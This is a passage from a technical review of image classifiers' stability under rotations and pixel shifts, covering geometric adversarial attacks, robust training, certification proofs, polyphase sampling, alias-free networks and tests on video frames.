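A network trained on randomly moved CIFAR-10 pictures with black gaps had partly adapted to the black triangles and not just to the rotation. Its worst-case accuracy was 60 per cent when the test pictures also had black gaps, but only 41 per cent when a mirror image of the picture filled the gaps.

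### Scattered angles and failed gradient searches

A classifier can mislabel a picture at one angle and get it right again at a larger one. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that led to errors for 50 ImageNet pictures, and these angles often formed separate groups with correct answers in between. Since they tried angles 2 degrees apart, the label can change and change back within a few degrees, at least in a picture that is already tilted.

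This pattern arises easily when two labels are nearly tied, because each small dip in the correct label's lead can then make the classifier wrong at a separate group of angles.

The ups and downs in the scores also make searches that follow gradients ineffective. Engstrom and colleagues started from a random rotation and shift and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that seemed to increase the network's loss fastest. On ImageNet, this left accuracy at 63.1 per cent, almost the same as the 63.4 per cent after one random move. Trying ten random moves and keeping the most harmful reduced accuracy to 47.8 per cent.

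Interpolation is one reason a gradient misleads. The gradient predicts how a pixel's value will change only while the pixel lies between the same four neighbours in the original picture. Near the edge of a 224-pixel picture, a point moves about two pixels per degree, so it passes to new neighbours roughly every half degree. The slope of the loss at one angle is therefore a poor guide to the loss a few degrees away. Pixel-wise attacks can adjust about 150,000 numbers in a colour picture of that size, and earlier research found that they reliably reach high losses by following gradients. A rotation and a shift have only three numbers to adjust, so a search that follows the gradient has few ways to get past a low local maximum of the loss.

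Random tries avoid this problem. If a share $p$ of the allowed moves causes an error, the chance that at least one of ten random moves does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}.$$

The chance that at least one of ten random tries causes an error is 89 per cent when $p$ is 0.2 and 40 per cent when $p$ is 0.05, but only about 1 per cent when a single combination out of 775 causes an error. In the plots by Engstrom and colleagues, only a small number of combinations caused errors for most pictures, but more than a fifth did for a significant fraction of pictures. Ten tries therefore cause errors on many pictures, and the full search causes more because it also finds the rare harmful combinations.

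ManiFool also follows gradients. On handwritten digits, its scores were only 1 to 9 per cent higher than those from Fawzi and Frossard's grid search, but the loss has fewer peaks for digits than for photographs. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that ManiFool might miss smaller harmful transformations on ImageNet. If it does, its scores there make the networks look more stable than they are.

Another way to avoid using gradients is to divide the range of transformations into blocks. The program in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) tests the centre of each block and subdivides the blocks most likely to contain the worst case. The method relies on a proof that, with bilinear interpolation, there is a limit to how fast pixel values can change as the angle changes.

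### Pixel-wise training does not help

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether training a network to resist small changes in every pixel also helps it handle rotation. One might expect it to, because this training makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy under rotation was 21 per cent for the pixel-wise-trained network and 25 per cent for the ordinary one. Under rotations and shifts together, it was 6 and 3 per cent respectively. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, pixel-wise training lowered worst-case accuracy from 26 to 1 per cent for rotations and shifts together, and from 90 to 34 per cent for shifts alone.

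This is probably because even slight movements can change pixel values by more than the pixel-wise limit allows, so this training doesn't cover them. When an adversary combined pixel-wise changes with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely separate. The MNIST results suggest that improving one can reduce the other, but they come from one small network, and the comparison does not include ImageNet.

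### Training on the worst of ten, and voting

The obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training pictures at random. This raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3 to 59 per cent but barely helped on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues had more success when they made ten random copies of each picture at every training step and trained only on the copy with the highest loss. The quantity to be minimised becomes

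$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_{10}}\,\max_{k}\;\ell\big(f(T(x_i,\Delta_k)),\,y_i\big).$$

If one move in 20 makes the classifier get a particular picture wrong, ordinary augmentation trains on such a move 5 per cent of the time. With ten randomly moved copies of the picture, at least one copy has a harmful move 40 per cent of the time, and training then concentrates on the copy with the largest loss. This method takes about six times as long as standard training.

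The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent for the three kinds of training. In the augmented and worst-of-ten rows, the moves used in training came from the same range as those used in the test.

| Training | Unaltered | One random move | Worst rotation | Worst shift | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 45.0 | 60.4 | 31.4 |
| Random augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 47.3 | 45.7 | 32.9 |
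| Worst of ten | 76.1 | 73.2 | 61.1 | 61.2 | 52.8 |

The augmented network was more accurate on randomly moved pictures than on unaltered ones, presumably because it rarely trained on an upright, centred picture. It also did worse than the standard network under the worst shifts. Worst-of-ten training avoided both problems, and its gains were almost entirely on rotations and on rotations combined with shifts. Under shifts alone, worst-case accuracy rose by less than one point.

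Kanbak and colleagues similarly took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on the harmful copies that ManiFool had found. After one more pass through the data, its stability score rose from 1.13 to 1.78. Training on random transformations of comparable size raised it only to 1.55. The full procedure, with five passes, lowered accuracy by 0.6 per cent.

Voting, which requires no new training, makes several randomly shifted and rotated copies of a picture, with rotations of up to 15 degrees, and chooses the label that the network gives most often. It raised the standard ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy from 31 to 40 per cent. For a network given worst-of-ten training, voting raised worst-case accuracy from 53 to 56 per cent, the best result that Engstrom and colleagues achieved on ImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 75 per cent, so a shift or rotation could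 still make the network mislabel about a quarter of the pictures it otherwise labelled correctly.

Voting can lower accuracy if the network classifies the copies poorly. A picture that an adversary has already turned by 30 degrees may end up turned by as much as 45 degrees in some copies. On MNIST, voting reduced the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy from 26 to 19 per cent.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) also tries to stabilise the parts of the picture that a prediction depends on. It adds a training penalty based on attribution maps, which estimate how much each region contributes to the label. In one example, the baseline model's label for a milk can changes to "cocktail shaker" after rotation, although its attribution map stays on the same region. The retrained model labels the rotated can correctly. Directing a model to the right region is therefore not always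 enough, but one chosen example cannot show how common the problem is.

### Building rotation into the network

Rotation-equivariant networks are designed so that their feature maps change predictably when the image rotates, which ordinary convolution doesn't guarantee. A simple version applies each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. When the image rotates by 90 degrees, the filter's four feature maps rotate too and exchange places. Their average over all positions and orientations stays the same, provided that strides and borders don't interfere.

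On a square pixel grid, rotational symmetry is exact only for quarter-turns. A 3-degree rotation requires interpolation and falls between the orientations of the network's filters. Adding orientations or using filters designed to rotate smoothly brings the network closer to equivariance at small angles, but doesn't recover detail that interpolation has blurred.

These networks are still in use. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses E2CNN, Weiler and Cesa's 2019 design, to estimate how far a handwritten digit has been turned. The task depends on equivariance, since a fully invariant network would give the same answer at every angle. The paper also proves limits on how much the estimate can change when noise alters the pixels, but not when the digit is rotated slightly.

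### Proofs that cover every angle

A search that tries 31 angles can miss an error between two of them. A certificate is a proof that the label stays correct at every angle in a range. This is difficult to prove because each pixel's value follows an irregular curve as the image rotates.

To find a pixel's value after a rotation by $\theta$, the program turns its position back by $\theta$ and reads the original picture at the resulting point $(i_\theta, j_\theta)$. With bilinear interpolation the value is

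$$g(\theta) = \sum_{k,l} x_{k,l}\,\max(0,\,1-|i_\theta - k|)\,\max(0,\,1-|j_\theta - l|),$$

where $x_{k,l}$ are the original pixels. At most four terms are above zero. As the angle changes, the point moves along an arc, and the slope of $g$ can jump whenever the point passes between new neighbours.

DeepG, a method that Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, encloses this curve between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe the procedure and introduce a faster version. For the lower line, the program first calculates $g$ at a few angles and fits a line $A\theta + B$ that lies just below those values. The curve might still dip below the line between the sampled angles, so the program calculates a limit $\mathcal{L}$ on how fast the gap $r(\theta) = g(\theta) - A\theta - B$ can change. Within an interval of width $w$ and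 midpoint $\theta_m$,

$$r(\theta) \ge r(\theta_m) - \mathcal{L}\,\frac{w}{2}.$$

If the gap can change by at most 0.2 per degree and the interval is 0.1 degrees wide, the gap can fall at most 0.01 below its value at the midpoint. The program lowers the line enough to allow for the largest such fall and finds an upper line in the same way.

A verifier then calculates the range of scores the network could give each label for any picture whose pixels all lie between their lines. The proof is complete if the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score.

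The proof can fail even if the label never changes, because the lines also allow pictures that no rotation could produce. Narrower intervals reduce this problem. For one network trained on handwritten digits, Cohen and colleagues certified 86 per cent of the pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way using 6-degree intervals. With 1-degree intervals, they certified 98 per cent, which was every picture the network had originally labelled correctly. Their faster version took 0.4 seconds per picture at this setting, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG.

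*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same method, DeepG, to prove that a network misclassifies some adversarial examples throughout a range of geometric transformations. So an error at one angle may persist when the image is turned slightly further.

Another approach, smoothing, takes a majority vote of the network's predictions on many randomly altered copies of an image, and uses the size of the majority to estimate how much the image can change without changing the label. Li and colleagues developed a version for geometric transformations in 2021. Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it is easier to apply to large networks, but Cohen and colleagues object that it doesn't provide the deterministic guarantees that safety-critical uses require.

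### Certified results at a few degrees

Results are much weaker for more varied pictures. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues certified 65 per cent of pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, with a network that was 74 per cent accurate. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, they certified 18 per cent for rotations of up to 5 degrees, although the network was 59 per cent accurate. These tests used 100 pictures each and networks much smaller than a ResNet-50.

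Training can make the proof easier but the network less accurate. A TinyImageNet network trained for a rival certification method was only 26 per cent accurate, and Cohen and colleagues certified 13 per cent of its pictures at 5 degrees, or half of those it labelled correctly. The share was less than a third for the other, more accurate network, but that network still had more certified pictures in total.

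Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend the proofs to camera movements in three dimensions. Turning the camera about its line of sight rotates the picture. For turns of 0 to 5 degrees, they certified 61 per cent of the handwritten digits and 69 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Over the same range, they certified only 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures for tilting the camera up or down and 7 per cent for turning it sideways. Both of these movements shift the whole picture and change its perspective.

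None of the 600 tests on networks that classify German traffic signs certified a picture as stable. But 178 of the tests ran out of time, so some of those pictures may be stable. Black gaps at the borders do not explain the result, because filling them with reflected parts of the picture made no difference.

Durand and colleagues also tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible to an approaching aircraft. The network had no special training for robustness, and they certified only 1 per cent of its test pictures for camera rotations of 1 degree. For the other 99 per cent, their method could not rule out an error, but a 1-degree turn would not necessarily change the network's answer.

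## Can a classifier be made stable under shifts, and what does it cost?

Several designs guarantee that the prediction never changes under cyclic shifts by whole pixels, usually with a loss of no more than two points of accuracy. A transformer built to avoid aliasing keeps its prediction 99.4 per cent of the time under half-pixel shifts, but takes seven times as long to train. No method guarantees a stable label for every picture under crop shifts, which are closer to what a turning camera produces.

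### Blurring before sampling

Zhang's 2019 remedy changes the layers that discard positions. An ordinary max-pooling layer takes the largest value in a small block, then moves two positions and repeats. Zhang's version takes the maximum around every position, blurs the result, and then keeps every second value. Developers have to retrain the network after the change.

How much blurring helps depends on the dataset. Chaman and Dokmanić tested it in ResNet-18 under random cyclic shifts. On CIFAR-10, with shifts of up to three pixels, a blur five pixels wide raised consistency from 90.9 to 98.2 per cent. On ImageNet, with shifts of up to 32 pixels, it raised consistency from 80.4 to 87.9 per cent. Accuracy on unshifted pictures rose by about two points on both datasets.

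Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred ImageNet networks with one-pixel shifts. When small pictures were embedded in a larger canvas, the top label changed about 15 per cent of the time. When the crop was shifted instead, the networks were stable on typical photographs but changed their label for up to 20 per cent of the least typical ones. Even an ideal blur can't guarantee stability when a ReLU follows it. Chaman and Dokmanić add that too much blurring reduces accuracy.

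### Keeping every position

A network with no strides doesn't need blur to be stable under shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained an exactly stable network of this kind on CIFAR-10, using a design similar to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Its accuracy was about 80 per cent, roughly the same as that of a similar network with strides.

This shows that a small network can be fully invariant without losing accuracy, but 80 per cent is low compared with the 90 per cent or more reached by the ResNets that Chaman and Dokmanić trained on the same dataset. The computation is prohibitive for large pictures.

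### Letting the picture choose the grid

A stride of 2 can sample a row in two ways, by keeping the even positions or the odd ones. Ordinary networks always keep the even ones. When the picture moves by one pixel, the values on the even positions move to the odd ones and vice versa, so the network gets a different set of values. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić let the content decide. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, forms both candidates,

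$$y_0(n) = x(2n), \qquad y_1(n) = x(2n+1),$$

and keeps the one with the larger norm, which is the one with the larger sum of squares. In a picture, a stride of 2 gives four candidates and a stride of $s$ gives $s^2$. The layer adds up the squares over all its channels, so every channel uses the same grid.

The table shows this for a row of eight values and for the same row after a cyclic shift by one position. The sums of squares are in brackets.

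| Row | Even positions | Odd positions | Ordinary stride keeps | Polyphase sampling keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 4, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0, 0 (16) | 0, 1, 2, 0 (5) | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4, 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 2 (5) | 0, 4, 0, 0 (16) | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 4, 0, 0 |

The ordinary stride produces values that add up to 4 for the first row and 3 for the second. Polyphase sampling produces the same values for both rows, so a later ReLU can't make them differ.

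In other cases a one-pixel shift moves the output by a whole position, as it would have if the odd candidate had won in the first row. For this reason, *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out that the method isn't equivariant in the usual sense. A classifier that ends with a global average doesn't need that kind of equivariance.

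With filters that wrap around at the borders, four ResNets kept all their predictions on CIFAR-10 under cyclic shifts, even before training. ResNet-18 also kept all its predictions on ImageNet, and its accuracy there rose from 64.9 to 67.1 per cent. The guarantee fails only when two candidates have exactly the same norm. When Chaman and Dokmanić combined the method with blurring, such ties affected 2 of the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures with one blur and 10 with another.

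The method makes predictions stable whether or not they are right. Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, a change none of the networks had seen in training. The polyphase network's predictions still never changed under shifts, but only 45 per cent of them were correct. The blurred network's consistency fell from 98.2 to 89.2 per cent. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives the extreme case of a network that always outputs zeros, which is perfectly shift-invariant but useless. It proposes that the network should learn how to pick its grid in training instead of following a fixed rule about energy.

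Polyphase sampling's guarantee does not cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel. A half-pixel shift produces values that were on neither grid, so the candidates differ before and after the shift.

### Removing aliasing from every layer

Alias-free networks keep the fixed grid but stop each layer from producing detail too fine for the grid to represent. The nonlinear function makes this difficult. Chaman and Dokmanić state that if a network filtered its maps ideally and replaced ReLU with a power $y^m$, the sampled totals would still agree after a shift. This is true for squares but not for higher powers in general. In the earlier example with an ideal filter, one sampled row is a single 1 among zeros, and the other is the endless series with central values $-0.21$, $0.64$, $0.64$ and $-0.21$. The squares add up to 1 in both rows, but the cubes add up to 1 in the first row and 0.5 in the second.

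A finer grid repairs this. Suppose the network first computes the values halfway between the existing ones by sinc interpolation. Each row then contains all the values of both, and the cubes add up to 1.5 in each case. An alias-free nonlinear layer works this way:

1. Interpolate the map onto a grid twice as fine.
2. Apply the nonlinear function to every value.
3. Remove all frequencies that the original grid can't hold.
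4. Return to the original grid.

The finer grid can represent all the frequencies that squaring creates, so when the layer uses squaring as its activation, its output shifts exactly with any fractional shift of its input. With ReLU or the smoother GELU, a small error remains.

Michaeli and colleagues therefore used polynomials in their alias-free version of ConvNeXt, so its stability under fractional cyclic shifts can be proved. In their tests, it was about one percentage point less accurate than the unmodified network. The gap was larger in Shifman and Weiss's sample of 1,000 pictures, where the alias-free version was 74.9 per cent accurate and the unmodified network 78.3 per cent.

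### An alias-free transformer

Michaeli and Soudry applied the same approach to XCiT in 2025. They kept XCiT's series of small convolutions, which shrink the picture in steps, and filtered before each step, because a single filter strong enough to prevent aliasing at a stride of 16 would remove most of the fine detail. They also removed the positional encodings and rescaled all tokens in a layer by one shared measure of spread instead of the usual separate measure for each token.

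They did not have to change the attention calculation. As noted earlier, a shift leaves tables such as $K^\top V$ unchanged, and the proof uses frequencies. Write $\hat K_i(\omega)$ and $\hat V_j(\omega)$ for the content of column $i$ of $K$ and column $j$ of $V$ at frequency $\omega$. By Parseval's theorem, which relates a sum over positions to one over frequencies,

$$(K^\top V)_{ij} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \hat K_i(\omega)\,\overline{\hat V_j(\omega)}\,d\omega.$$

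A shift by $\tau$ multiplies both $\hat K_i(\omega)$ and $\hat V_j(\omega)$ by $e^{\mathrm{i}\omega\tau}$. The bar denotes the complex conjugate, so the second factor becomes $e^{-\mathrm{i}\omega\tau}$ and cancels the first. The table $K^\top V$ therefore stays the same, even when $\tau$ is a fraction of a token.

The same argument applies to the table that XCiT builds from $K$ and $Q$. Since shifts don't change this table, the network can apply any function to it, including softmax.

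Michaeli and Soudry compared the unmodified XCiT-Small with the alias-free version and a version that uses polyphase sampling. All figures except the training times are percentages on ImageNet under cyclic shifts. The worst-case rows use the two grids of 169 positions described earlier.

| | Unmodified | Polyphase sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.0 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | 91.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
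| Consistency, half-pixel shifts | 89.8 | 94.0 | 99.4 |
| Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel grid | 70.9 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel grid | 71.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| Training time in hours, on eight GPUs | 69 | 98 | 487 |

Polyphase sampling would be the better choice if only whole-pixel shifts mattered, because it achieves the same worst-case accuracy as the alias-free network in a fifth of the training time. The alias-free network's longer training is worthwhile for half-pixel shifts, which an adversary can use to lower its accuracy by only 0.7 points.

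The half-pixel test also overstates how stable polyphase sampling is. The network gives the same output for positions that differ by whole pixels, so the 169 positions amount to only four different inputs: no fractional shift, half a pixel horizontally, half a pixel vertically, and both. Michaeli and Soudry expect polyphase sampling to do worse when the adversary can use other fractions.

The alias-free transformer falls short of 100 per cent consistency because it keeps GELU. Replacing GELU with polynomials in the smaller XCiT-Nano raised half-pixel consistency from 98.4 to 99.6 per cent, but lowered accuracy from 70.4 to 65.8 per cent. The same guarantee lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by only about one point. Most of the transformer's accuracy loss came from the few layers that turn the picture into tokens. Polyphase sampling also lowered the small transformer's accuracy, by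 two points.

The extra training time comes mainly from repeatedly converting between pixels and frequencies, which current graphics processors handle inefficiently. The comparison with the unmodified network is inexact because that network trained with batches of 1,024 images, while the alias-free and polyphase networks used batches of 512. Of those two, the alias-free network took five times as long to train.

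The built-in stability can raise or lower accuracy on other datasets, depending on how the network is trained. When Michaeli and Soudry trained their ImageNet networks further on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, the alias-free XCiT-Small was 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate than the unmodified one. When they trained both versions from scratch on these datasets, the alias-free one was 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate.

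### Averaging in place of fixed positions

In April 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues proposed a much less demanding remedy that doesn't change the strides. They start from a pretrained VGG-16. One variant, called Final, replaces the fully connected layers with a global average and a single small layer, which cuts the number of weights to train from 5.2 million to 82,000. Another, called Multi, takes averages after each pooling layer and feeds all of them to the last layer.

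Final, the version described earlier, reduced the average loss of accuracy under large shifts from 0.09 to 0.06, and Multi reduced it to 0.05. Accuracy averaged over the shifts was 64 per cent for the original network, 66.4 per cent for Final and 63.6 per cent for Multi. The abstract reports 66.4 per cent accuracy together with a loss of 0.05, but no single version achieved both.

These changes address large movements but don't guarantee stability under a one-pixel shift. The periodic rise and fall in accuracy remains because the pooling layers still discard positions. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues avoid black borders by tiling the plane with copies of the picture and cutting out a displaced window. This is equivalent to a cyclic shift, so the results don't show how the variants respond when new scenery enters the frame.

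### Why the guarantees weaken under crop shifts

The proofs for polyphase sampling and the alias-free networks cover only cyclic shifts, so they don't establish how a network responds to the strip that enters the frame in a crop shift. Chaman and Dokmanić note that each layer carries the change at the border further inwards and amplifies it.

In polyphase sampling, a single pixel at the edge can also change the grid for the whole picture. Suppose a scene has the values 2, 0, 0, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and a window shows the first eight. The layer keeps the even positions, 2, 0, 2, 0, because their sum of squares is 8, while that of the odd positions, 0, 2, 1, 0, is 5. If the window moves one place to the right, the 2 at the left edge drops out and the sum for its grid falls to 4. The layer then switches to the other grid and outputs 0, 2, 1, 0. The network now samples the middle of the scene at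 different points, although the values there haven't changed.

In a large picture, one strip holds little of the energy, so the grid switches only when the candidates' energies were nearly equal. Such near-ties may be common in smooth feature maps, where neighbouring positions have similar values, but switching then does less harm because the two candidates are also similar.

Chaman and Dokmanić measured how much consistency polyphase sampling loses on CIFAR-10 when shifts are not cyclic. They used ordinary zero padding in the networks, added a three-pixel black border to each picture, and cut out random windows of the original size. With polyphase sampling, ResNet-18's consistency fell from the 100 per cent guaranteed under cyclic shifts to 95.1 per cent. The unmodified network scored 90.8 per cent, and one with a five-pixel blur instead of polyphase sampling also scored 95.1. Combining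 the two methods gave 96.3 per cent.

The alias-free ConvNeXt keeps more of its advantage. Under one-pixel crop shifts, it failed about a quarter as often as the ordinary network. But when Shifman and Weiss let an adversary move the crop by up to nine pixels, the alias-free network's label changed for 12 per cent of the pictures and its nearest neighbour for 45 per cent, compared with 25 and 79 per cent for the ordinary ConvNeXt of the same size. Michaeli and Soudry's alias-free transformer also had the highest worst-case accuracy of the transformers they tested under crop shifts of up to six pixels.

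A wide enough blank margin around the picture would restore the guarantees, because only blank pixels would then enter and leave. The margin increases computation, and it works only if the picture moves within it. It doesn't help when a camera turns, because real scenery then enters the frame.

### Finding the same crop again

Shifman and Weiss's own remedy, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, avoids this problem by choosing which part of the image the network classifies. Two overlapping windows on a scene share most of their smaller crops. If a program picks the same small crop from both, the classifier gets exactly the same pixels and must make the same prediction, whatever its architecture.

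The program gives each $k$-by-$k$ crop of an $n$-by-$n$ picture a score that depends only on the crop's pixels. It discards crops at the edge of the range and crops that don't outscore all eight neighbours. It then passes the highest-scoring remaining crop to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

The chance of picking the same crop follows from counting. An adversary who can move the window by one pixel in any direction has nine windows to choose from, including the original. Together they cover $n+2$ pixels in each direction, which is room for

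$$(n+2-k+1)^2 = (n-k+3)^2$$

crops. The area that all nine windows share is $n-2$ pixels wide and contains

$$(n-2-k+1)^2 = (n-k-1)^2$$

crops. If the highest-scoring crop of the whole area lies in the shared part, every window contains it and the program always picks it. Suppose that the highest score is equally likely to occur at any position. The share of pictures on which the adversary must fail is then at least

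$$\left(\frac{n-k-1}{n-k+3}\right)^2.$$

With $n = 224$ and $k = 140$, the values Shifman and Weiss used, the bound is $(83/87)^2$, or 91 per cent. Larger crops lower the bound, to 73 per cent for $k = 200$, because fewer of them fit in the shared area. Smaller crops raise it but show the classifier less of the picture, and a 140-pixel crop already covers only 39 per cent of it.

The argument holds even if the score doesn't find the object. To demonstrate this, Shifman and Weiss scored each crop by multiplying it by a filter of fixed random numbers, adding up the products, and taking the remainder after dividing by a constant. They also tried a "Mexican hat" filter, which favours crops whose centre stands out from its surroundings. With DINOv2, accuracy fell from 84.1 per cent to 82.7 with the random filter and 82.4 with the Mexican hat.

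The table gives results for the random filter, in per cent. "Stable" means that the output survived every one-pixel crop shift.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with selection | Stable labels, alone | Stable labels, with selection | Stable neighbours, alone | Stable neighbours, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 82.7 | 93.5 | 98.7 | 62.4 | 94.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 78.1 | 94.4 | 98.3 | 65.6 | 94.5 |
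| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 67.8 | 85.4 | 97.9 | 57.0 | 95.2 |

Shifman and Weiss call the loss of accuracy negligible. That is fair for DINOv2, but ConvNeXt-L lost more than five points. The method is most useful for programs that rely on the representation, where it raised the share of stable neighbours by 29 to 38 points.

For labels, the guarantee adds little, because its bound of 91 per cent is lower than the 93.5 per cent that DINOv2 achieved on its own. The measured figure of 98.7 per cent is much higher than the bound because the classifier usually gives the same label even when the program picks a different crop. The bound is also an average over pictures, so it doesn't guarantee the result for any single picture.

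The bound falls to 42 per cent for shifts of up to nine pixels, although 90 per cent of DINOv2's labels were stable. The proof also covers only whole-pixel shifts, whereas shifts in camera images are mostly fractional. After a half-pixel shift, no crop has exactly the same values as before, so the random score would probably pick an unrelated crop. The Mexican hat's score changes gradually, so it should usually pick nearly the same crop. Shifman and Weiss suggest computing a finer grid of pixels before choosing a crop, but leave this to future work.

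The method can be exact for cyclic shifts. If the crops wrap around the edges, a picture and its shifted copy contain the same $n^2$ crops, so the same crop always scores highest. With these crops, DINOv2's predictions never changed under whole-pixel shifts, and its accuracy was 83.9 per cent.

### Does stability under shifts make pixel-wise changes more dangerous?

A network whose output stays the same when an image shifts may be more sensitive to small changes in pixel values. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) prove this for a simple case in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* and find signs of it in trained networks. They consider only cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

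Singla and colleagues start with a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels and compares it with a threshold. Suppose it must give a picture and all its shifted copies the same label. Across all the shifts, each pixel's value appears at every position, so the average score depends only on the picture's total brightness. They prove that the classifier with the widest safety margin gives every pixel the same weight, so it can separate two classes only by their brightness.

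Their example has two pictures of $d$ pixels. Both are grey (0) except for one pixel, which is white (1) in the first picture and black ($-1$) in the second. A classifier that needn't tolerate shifts can put all its weight on that pixel. An attacker then has to turn the white dot grey, an $\ell_2$ change of 1. The shift-invariant classifier looks at the total, which the attacker can reduce from 1 to 0 by darkening every pixel by $1/d$. The size of that change is

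$$\sqrt{d \cdot \frac{1}{d^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this is 1/224, or about 0.004, which is too small to see. Singla and colleagues prove that an idealised, infinitely wide convolutional network with a global average has the same weakness on this task. Real networks they trained on the task behaved much as the formula predicts.

In their cleanest test with real data, they trained networks on handwritten digits. Each network had one layer of filters as large as the image, and the networks differed only in how far the filters could wrap around the image's borders. With no wrapping, each filter has only one position, so the network is fully connected. Consistency under random shifts rose from 18 per cent with no wrapping to 98 per cent with the most. The more consistent networks were less accurate under pixel-wise attacks.

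The evidence from larger networks is weaker. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least consistent convolutional network under shifts, at 78 per cent against more than 85 for the others, and the most robust to pixel-wise attacks. Two vision transformers were also less consistent than two ResNets and more robust to these attacks. But the designs differ in many other ways, such as in AlexNet's layers, and these differences could explain either result.

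Singla and colleagues also found a case where invariance helps. They built one artificial dataset from random patterns and another from pure waves, with odd frequencies in one class of waves and even frequencies in the other. With 50 patterns in each class, the average change needed to fool the network on the random patterns was 0.03 for a shift-invariant network and 0.11 for a fully connected one. On the waves, it was 0.27 for the shift-invariant network and 0.13 for the fully connected one. They explain that shifting a random pattern produces many new directions in which the data vary, and the classifier has to fit its boundary between all of them. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so invariance adds nothing new to fit.

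Singla and colleagues report that Kamath and colleagues (2020) found a similar trade-off for rotation. Training on rotated pictures made networks more stable under rotation but less robust to pixel-wise attacks, both in ordinary convolutional networks and in ones with built-in equivariance.

These results don't show that the remedies for one-pixel failures make networks easier to attack. Singla and colleagues did not compare a ResNet with a copy that used polyphase sampling or alias-free layers, and an ordinary ResNet is already fairly consistent under shifts. The loss of robustness in their example is also large because the classifier has to give the same answer wherever the dot appears. If a linear classifier only has to tolerate shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, it can divide its weight equally among nine pixels. The attacker then needs a change of $1/\sqrt 9$, or about 0.33,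 which is about 75 times as large as 1/224.

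## Does the weakness appear in camera footage and in models that answer questions about images?

The weakness appears in both. In a 2019 test on video, an ordinary ImageNet network got at least one very similar neighbouring frame wrong for at least 22 per cent of the frames it labelled correctly. That figure includes the effect of every change between frames, not just movement. In a 2025 test, vision-language models changed their answer for 11 to 24 per cent of pictures under at least one of eight small sideways shifts.

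### Neighbouring frames of a video

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, chose one random frame from each clip in two video collections and compared it with up to ten frames on either side, about a third of a second each way. Neighbouring frames can look different when the camera or the object moves fast, so four people checked more than 71,000 pairs. They rejected a pair if it showed a lot of motion, a large change in background or blur, or a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, in only one frame. They kept 81 per cent of the pairs, which left 3,139 starting frames with a median of 20 similar neighbours each.

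The score is worst-case accuracy, measured on the similar neighbouring frames instead of shifted copies, so the whole set counts as wrong if the model misclassifies a single neighbour. The table gives percentage accuracy on the starting frames and on the worst neighbours. The first pair of columns covers clips from ImageNet's video collection, and the second covers clips from YouTube.

| Network | ImageNet clips, start | ImageNet clips, worst | YouTube clips, start | YouTube clips, worst |
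|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet training only | 67.5 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50, further trained on video frames | 80.8 | 65.7 | 91.4 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-152, further trained on video frames | 84.8 | 70.2 | 92.9 | 84.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained against pixel-wise changes | 54.3 | 40.8 | 53.6 | 43.2 |

The abstract gives median losses of 16 and 10 points for the two collections. The 10-point figure looks too low, since most networks in the detailed YouTube results lose between 13 and 17 points.

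These losses are large partly because the score takes the worst of about 20 frames. If a network failed independently on 1 per cent of frames, 18 per cent of 20-frame sets would contain at least one failure. Real failures cluster, so this is only a guide, but it shows how a modest error rate per frame can produce a large loss. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested a dozen architectures with a milder score. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best classifiers in that test lost only about 3 per cent of accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Which score matters depends on the use. A program that averages its labels over a second of video can tolerate one bad frame, but a braking system that acts on each frame may not.

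### What changes between two frames?

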